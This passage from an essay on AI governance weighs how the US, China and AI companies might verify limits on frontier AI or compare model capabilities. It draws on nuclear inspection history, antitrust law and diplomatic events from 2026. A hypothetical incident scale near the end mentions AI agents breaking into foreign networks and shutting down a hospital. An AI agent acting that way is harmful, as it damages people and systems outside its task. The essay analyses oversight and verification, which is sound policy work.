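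The legal risk of judging a rival depends on the method. A company that buys access to a competitor's model and tests it has made no agreement about how to compete. If an evaluator told two companies only whether their models were within a set margin of each other, they would learn less than if they exchanged scores. But if they then used the result to agree on how long to wait, that agreement could still be illegal.

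American law offers some partial remedies. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop customers or other companies from suing. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. To use it for an agreement on slowing or comparing AI models, the government would have to decide that doing so served national defence, which the Act defines quite broadly.

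Congress could also impose the delay, so that companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and it wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches. An inspector could check each company's compliance without finding out who was ahead. But an equal wait wouldn't close any gap between the companies, so one that believed it was behind might object.

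## Would Washington and Beijing accept the monitoring?

In early 1963, Khrushchev offered the Americans three inspections a year on Soviet soil. The inspectors would have checked whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or secret nuclear tests, which seismologists couldn't always tell apart. The Americans wanted seven. The two governments also disagreed about other things and never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

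Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats the episode as a warning to anyone who wants verifiable limits on AI. He points out that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

Science couldn't have settled the matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union could be either earthquakes or explosions, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose at random which to visit.

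| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one test in a year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 62% |
| 7 | 55% | 91% |
| 18 | 90% | 99.9% |

The table doesn't show what risk of discovery would make a ban safe to sign, because that depends on the government. A cautious one might give up cheating at a 28% risk, while a reckless one might carry on at 55%. But every extra visit would have given foreign officials another chance to spy.

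### Why inspections are hard to accept

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley summarises, use this conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. A government has to see enough of its rival's forces to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If the least access one side will accept as proof is more than the most the other will grant, as with the demand for seven inspections and the offer of three, there is no deal, even if both sides would have kept to it.

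The conflict is worst when satellites can't do the monitoring and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at two features of a technology that affect how often this happens: how easily outsiders can distinguish its military use from its civilian use, and how closely it is integrated with civilian industry. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to distinguish, and they will see more that they have no need to see when the technology is part of ordinary industry.

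Vaynman and Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology, and Daley adds AI.

| | Can outsiders distinguish its uses? | Is it part of civilian industry? | What else would inspectors see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Usually, even from space | Hardly | Little besides missiles |
| Biotechnology | With difficulty, since one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons | Deeply | Valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons |
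| Large AI data centres | They can see the building but not what it is computing | Deeply | Customers' work, research methods, perhaps military projects |

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley attributes this partly to the technology and partly to negotiators' disputes over commercial secrets, export controls and biodefence research.

He puts AI data centres somewhere between silos and biotechnology. That seems right for a limit on large training runs, which need a lot of visible equipment. A comparison of capability looks more like the biotechnology case, because a finished model is a file and the same model can write a customer's emails or search a foreign network for weaknesses.

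### Daley's feedback loop

Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size before it starts. AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint office would compare the records with lists of chips, and it could ask for a visit if something didn't fit. He expects the treaty to run into trouble in four steps:

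1. China fears that the records will reveal more than whether it is complying, so it limits what it hands over.
2. With less information, American analysts can't rule out a hidden training run.
3. Opponents of the treaty in Washington point to this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes China's original fear worse.

The loop works equally well with the countries swapped.

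Better monitoring can make a treaty harder to agree. Analysts could use AI to spot an undeclared training run, but they could also use it to extract secrets from dull records more quickly. Monthly totals might show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. Each government would also have to consider what its rival might learn from the stored records in ten years, with much better AI.

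American suspicions about China show how high the standard of proof could be. Chinese officials say that their country is focusing on practical uses of AI and isn't racing to build AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that many Americans in the field can't believe this, and wonder whether China has an AGI programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". A list of Chinese data centres can't settle the question, because a secret programme would be left off it. Inspectors would have to search for undeclared sites, including on military bases.

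### How much proof is enough?

Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley describes it, separates what instruments can detect from what governments consider adequate. Experts can say how small an explosion a seismometer will register, how often it will give a false alarm and what it would cost to evade detection. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

People sometimes use the remaining risk of cheating to argue for what they already wanted. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, both sides knew that a test could be muffled in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents of a ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater and said any chance of success was too much. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed, and what would happen to a government that got caught. Both sides made technical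 arguments, but they couldn't settle on technical grounds how much risk was acceptable.

An AI treaty would invite the same dispute. Its negotiators would have to decide how small a hidden training run the inspectors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be attempts to kill the treaty. The American constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 votes out of 100 can stop a treaty. A senator who dislikes the treaty for other reasons can always object that it isn't verifiable.

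The same applies to a test of comparable capability, which gives critics even more to dispute. They could object to the margin, the choice of skills or the harness, or argue that one side might be hiding a model, and each objection would be partly right.

### Separating the answer from the secrets

Daley's main remedy, which he calls *filterability*, is to design the system so that it reveals only whether the inspected country is complying, instead of relying on inspectors' promises to ignore whatever else they learn by accident. The inspected country should also be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Confidential computing and similar technology might provide part of this.

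He acknowledges that nobody has shown it can work against a determined state. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, a much narrower problem than verifying a whole treaty. Leaks that are harmless individually may also be revealing together, so he wants testers to try many repeated questions and combine the answers with other data. Even a perfect filter wouldn't stop an intelligence agency from combining the official answer with satellite pictures, job advertisements and its own spies' reports.

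He also proposes testing the doubts. The two countries would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to study. A panel that both trusted would then estimate how likely each kind was to succeed, and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. An opponent of the treaty could still raise an old objection, but others could weigh it against a tested estimate.

The Group of Scientific Experts is a rough precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system, and it started long before politicians agreed to the treaty. AI rivals can't spend twenty years on this, and Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones.

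### Have governments accepted worse?

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful that concerns about secrecy can be overcome. Nearly every country has agreed to disclose where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Companies also worried about their commercial secrets in those negotiations, and governments found ways to address their concerns. Baker concludes that, with the right preparations, verifying rules on large training runs would be no harder than challenges governments have already managed.

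The record of nuclear inspections supports him up to a point. In each of the three kinds of agreement he studied, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Undiscovered violations wouldn't appear in this record. Under earlier, weaker systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then made the system much stricter.

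Baker concludes from this history that it is worth starting with an incomplete agreement. The superpowers let inspectors count intermediate-range missiles before they allowed the same for long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. An AI agreement could likewise begin with a few data centres and a few simple checks, as long as the parties could extend it quickly once they wanted to. In Baker's account, which is nearly the opposite of Daley's loop, people get used to inspections, and each harmless one makes the next easier to accept.

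Both patterns have occurred, and it isn't obvious which would prevail with AI. One reason for doubt is that inspections might reveal how to improve the technology. A Soviet inspector who knew where the American bases were could have used this in a war, but not to design a better missile. An inspector at an AI laboratory might learn something that helps his own country's laboratories the next month. Nuclear rivals could also tolerate monitoring because each could still destroy the other, and Daley notes that rivals would lack this reassurance in a race that might end in a lasting monopoly.

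Baker's argument also depends on preparations that are far from complete, mainly secure ways of checking chips without exposing what they compute. He is concerned with rules about training, such as one that would halt a training run if the model's hacking skills reached a certain level "as measured by some objective benchmark". The United States and China have no benchmark that both regard as objective.

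### What would each side lose from a comparison?

Filterability is easier to imagine when monitoring checks a limit than when it compares capability. If a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, North can in principle prove that it has complied without revealing whether it used half that amount or a tenth. In a test of comparable capability, the gap between the two sides is one of the things the leader may want to hide. A filter can hide North's weights, methods and exact score, but South must still learn whether the two sides' capabilities are comparable.

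Repeated tests reveal more than a single test, even if each gives only a one-word answer. Suppose a monthly test gives the result "within the margin" from January to April and "outside" in May. If South's own model hasn't changed, South knows that North's improved sharply in about a month. South can then check its satellite images to see which data centre North had just finished, or ask which researchers had recently changed jobs. North could insist on one test a year instead, but then South might be dangerously far behind for eleven months without knowing.

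The leader has the most to lose from the monitoring. A follower that learns it is well behind may try harder, and one that learns *where* it is behind can aim its research there. Just knowing that something is possible can save years of searching. If the test showed that North's model could do a task South's researchers had thought impossible with present methods, they would stop looking for reasons why it couldn't work. The American government would probably see itself as the leader, since all the main estimates put Chinese models behind.

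But Beijing might not welcome the result either, because it would not obviously help China get more advanced chips. Washington restricts China's access to those chips to preserve the American lead. American officials could cite a large gap in a joint test as evidence that the restrictions were working and should stay, or a small gap as a reason to tighten them.

A verified gap could help China in other negotiations, though. According to the Los Angeles Times, Beijing might follow a familiar pattern in AI talks, saying it is behind and asking for better terms because of it. Many in Washington now think this happened when China joined the World Trade Organization. Daniel Remler, who took part in AI talks with China for the State Department, says leaders of top Chinese laboratories have talked openly about their shortage of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up. They may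 be telling the truth, but a government that gains from looking weak has a reason to do badly on the test.

### Warning each other instead

Daley thinks a smaller bargain, which he calls *reciprocal warning*, is more likely to succeed. Each side would tell the other before starting a very large training run, but neither would agree to a limit. This makes sense if both countries expect to keep developing AI, if neither thinks a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and if the harm from a rushed response to a surprise would outweigh the benefits of secrecy.

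A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how these conditions work. North thinks it has a 60% chance of making the next great breakthrough before South. Suppose that whoever makes it in secret stays ahead for good. North would gain 100 by winning and lose 100 if South won, so secrecy is worth 60 − 40 = 20 to North. If each side warned the other, the one behind would have time to respond and neither would win for good. Both would also avoid some panicky and expensive reactions to rumours, which is worth 5 to each. North prefers secrecy because 20 is more than the 5 it would gain from warnings. South expects to lose 20 from secrecy, so it prefers warnings.

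North might change its mind if it thought the winner had only a one-in-five chance of staying ahead. Secrecy would then be worth 4, which is less than 5. North might also change its mind if it feared a permanent defeat more than it wanted a permanent victory. If defeat is worth −200 and victory is still worth 100, secrecy is worth 60 − 80 = −20, and North should accept the warnings even though it expects to win.

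The bargain is easiest when each side has a 50% chance, because secrecy is then worth nothing to either. Two rivals that knew they were level would have a good reason to exchange warnings, but they would first need a way to find out that they were level. A leader that overestimated its lead would turn down a deal that was in its interest.

A warning is also useful only if it comes early. If inspectors discover an undeclared run after the developer has trained and copied the model, it is too late for their government to act. Daley therefore wants records that inspectors can check during training, a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections. Because models can also gain abilities from more computing after training, warnings about training runs will gradually cover fewer of the important gains in ability.

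### What the two governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks about the dangers of AI in 2023, near San Francisco, and both presidents seemed to want an emergency channel. The next round, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, says the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That November, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but they did not set up inspections to check this.

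According to Sullivan, the Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after the appearance of Claude Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals.

In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government's text mentions testing or comparing models. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that the two presidents had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree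 to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Both governments have domestic work to do before they can use the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a threshold for notifying each other, as well as some technical staff to run the channel. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, so even this channel involves the conflict between reassurance and secrecy. Reuters' sources, cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), said that in mid-November the channel still wasn't working and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

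In a speech in New York on 10 November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would bring them closer to a shared test than anything in the September texts. It could still amount to very little, since officials can exchange documents about testing without running any models.

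Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

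The next day, Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Reuters' report of his interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention an exchange of testing practices. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding isn't in any written statement from the meeting. Without a text, the two sides could easily remember the understanding differently, and even a written version would be hard to verify. An outsider watching a missile launch couldn't tell whether an officer had made the decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

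### What each government rejects

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but added that "we have to watch it". In September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). His officials also want to keep the American lead. In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

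Beijing objects most strongly to the restrictions on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting advanced chips from abroad, and two Chinese ministries protested. China also opposes what its foreign ministry calls closed and exclusive groupings. It made this complaint when the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

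The two governments seem to want different results from a comparison. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has said that a fair relationship means neither side seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in the Los Angeles Times' China Watch supplement rather than the newspaper's own reporting. A finding that the two countries were level would fit that aim well. Washington aims to stay ahead, so many officials there would treat the same finding as a failure and might respond by speeding up AI development.

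Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says cooperation is harder because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. The September agreement suggests this has changed somewhat, though it commits the two governments only to exchanging views and reporting incidents.

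A more modest scheme might fit within these limits. The two countries could agree on common terms for AI risks and on levels of response, without sharing their models. In a hypothetical version, an AI agent breaking into a foreign company's computers would be a level-two incident that required a phone call within a day, and one shutting down a hospital would be a level-four incident that required a call within the hour. Neither government would have to reveal how good its models were, so the country in the lead would have little to lose.

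The scheme would give the incident channel the threshold that Triolo says it needs, and officials would get some practice deciding together whether an event met an agreed definition. That might be difficult, given that the two governments haven't agreed on a name for the technology. If Washington reported that an American agent had broken into a Chinese network, Beijing would learn something about what American models can do, so American officials would have to decide each time whether the warning was worth revealing that.
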